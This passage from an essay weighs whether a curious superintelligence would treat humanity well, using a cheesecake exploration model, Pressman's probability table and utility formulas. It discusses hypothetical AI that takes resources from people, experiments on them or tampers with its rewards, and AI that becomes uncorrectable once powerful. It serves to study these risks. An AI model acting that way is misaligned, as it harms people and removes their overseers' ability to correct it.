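They make the same argument about boredom. Imagine a superintelligence that wants to eat tasty cheesecake and controls a billion galaxies. It might use up one galaxy trying every plausible recipe, then turn the rest into the best cheesecake it found and eat that until the end of time. It would know that a person would find this boring but have no reason to care.

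A simple model shows how little exploring such an agent needs to do. Suppose it will eat T cheesecakes, and the quality of each new recipe is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. If it tries n recipes and then repeats the best, it can expect a total quality of

n/2 + (T − n) × n/(n + 1)

The first term is what the agent gets while experimenting, and the second is what it gets from repeating the best recipe. Their sum is highest when n is close to √(2T), so the share of its future the agent should spend on new recipes shrinks as that future gets longer. With a million cheesecakes to eat, it should try about 1,400 recipes, or 0.14% of the cheesecakes. With a trillion, it should try about 1.4 million, or 0.00014%.

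An agent rewarded for information would never settle down like this, because it learns nothing from a familiar cheesecake. But it can fail in the opposite way, by moving through an endless series of mazes without repeating itself. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that a mind would not adopt a preference for novelty if it didn't start with one. The maze example suggests that a mind that does start with one can still fail.

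### Whether working agents get bored

John David Pressman, who writes about AI, is more hopeful. In a 2025 essay, Pressman asks whether AI systems that succeeded humanity would be worth valuing. The standard, borrowed from Yudkowsky, is that they be conscious, care about each other and have fun. Pressman gives a rough probability that they would have each of several qualities.

| Quality of the successors | Pressman's estimate |
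|---|---|
| They are conscious | 80% |
| There is more than one of them | 90% |
| They care about each other | 99% |
| They get bored | 90% |
| They avoid tampering with their own rewards | 80% |
| They keep choosing new things to learn | 90% |

The estimates for boredom and learning are based on engineering considerations. A model that predicts the next word from the previous ones tends to get stuck in loops, because each repetition makes another more likely. Pressman expects any working agent to need some way to break out of loops, and regards boredom as a way to do this over longer periods. As for learning, successful agents already tend to choose their own next tasks. In the Absolute Zero system, for example, a model invents programming problems for itself.

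These are good reasons to expect agents that avoid getting stuck, but weaker reasons to expect agents that value variety in the world. The cheesecake eater could be excellent at avoiding loops in its reasoning and still eat the same cheesecake forever. Pressman thinks boredom probably responds to how much an agent is learning or how predictable its experience has become, and a constant supply of new mazes would prevent boredom in either case. The essay concedes that people wouldn't find some forms of boredom valuable, which is one reason the estimate isn't higher.

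Multiplying the six estimates gives 46%, which Pressman lowers to about a third because the list is incomplete. Multiplying the chances that each quality is missing gives 0.00004%, which Pressman uses as the probability of a future with nothing of value.

Commenters objected that multiplying the estimates is correct only if the qualities are independent. The qualities probably aren't independent, since the same training methods would affect several of them at once. Without assuming independence, Pressman's six estimates are consistent with any chance from 29% to 80% that the successors have all the qualities. The chance that they have none could be as high as 1%, which is 25,000 times Pressman's figure.

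Another commenter argued that an AI could have many of these qualities, such as being self-aware, learning constantly and never getting stuck in a loop, and still want only paperclips, the standard example of a worthless goal. Others noted that, in Yudkowsky's view, losing even one essential quality may destroy nearly all the value, so the chance of losing all of them is the wrong thing to calculate. Pressman suggests taking the numbers seriously but not literally. Even if the numbers are right, they only address whether humanity's successors would be worth having and give people no reason to expect to survive alongside those successors.

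### Curiosity as one drive among several

Few people propose building an AI with curiosity as its only goal. In the interview where he defended curiosity, Musk said he would also tell Grok to remember to expand human consciousness. A second goal like this can change the outcome a great deal, even if it is much weaker than curiosity.

Suppose an agent could learn 100 units' worth of information by using all its resources for learning. It also cares a little about people, and x is the share of resources it leaves to them. Its score could take either of these forms:

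score = 100 × (1 − x) + x

score = 100 × (1 − x) + ln(x)

With the first formula, the agent values each unit of resources 100 times as much when it is used for learning, so the agent leaves people nothing. With the second, the first resources people receive matter much more than later ones, and the agent leaves them 1%. One per cent of the Sun's output is more than 20 million times the sunlight that reaches Earth. So people could do very well under an agent that is mostly curious, provided it also cares about them and is most reluctant to take away the last of what they have.

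If the agent also cares about people, the objections that rely on boring superstimuli are much weaker, because it could fill distant galaxies with mazes without harming anyone. The argument that free and healthy people are an inefficient source of truths is also much weaker, because the agent would not be keeping people for that purpose. Competition for resources remains dangerous only if the agent's concern for people is so weak, or takes such a form, that curiosity always overrides it.

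Alexander's point that interest isn't care applies however many drives the agent has. Curiosity might give an agent a reason to keep people alive, but it gives no reason to treat them well, and it may add a reason to experiment on them. The agent's other drives have to protect people, and they have to cover people's welfare and freedom as well as their survival. An agent that cared only about the number of living people could keep them all in tanks. Designers would also still find it difficult to give an AI exactly the goal they intended, and they would now have to get each drive and the balance between them right.

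The argument about calculation is stronger when the agent has other goals, because it can then choose what to investigate by working out what information would help achieve them. If its curiosity is only a means to those goals, it has good reason to replace curiosity with that calculation. Its interest in trivia would then disappear, along with any protection people got from being interesting.

Alexander would postpone the choice of goal. Musk could build an AI to follow orders, order it to be maximally curious, and tell it to stop if it began dissecting people. He couldn't take the decision back if he made the AI curious from the start. This plan is difficult for Musk to accept because he doesn't believe people can control AI far more intelligent than they are. *Tôi hy vọng AI sẽ đối xử tốt với chúng ta* (Minh Ngọc, 2026) reports that he said so again in November 2026 and added that he hoped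 it would treat humanity well. If he is right, nobody could correct an AI's mistaken understanding of curiosity once it had become powerful enough to act on it.
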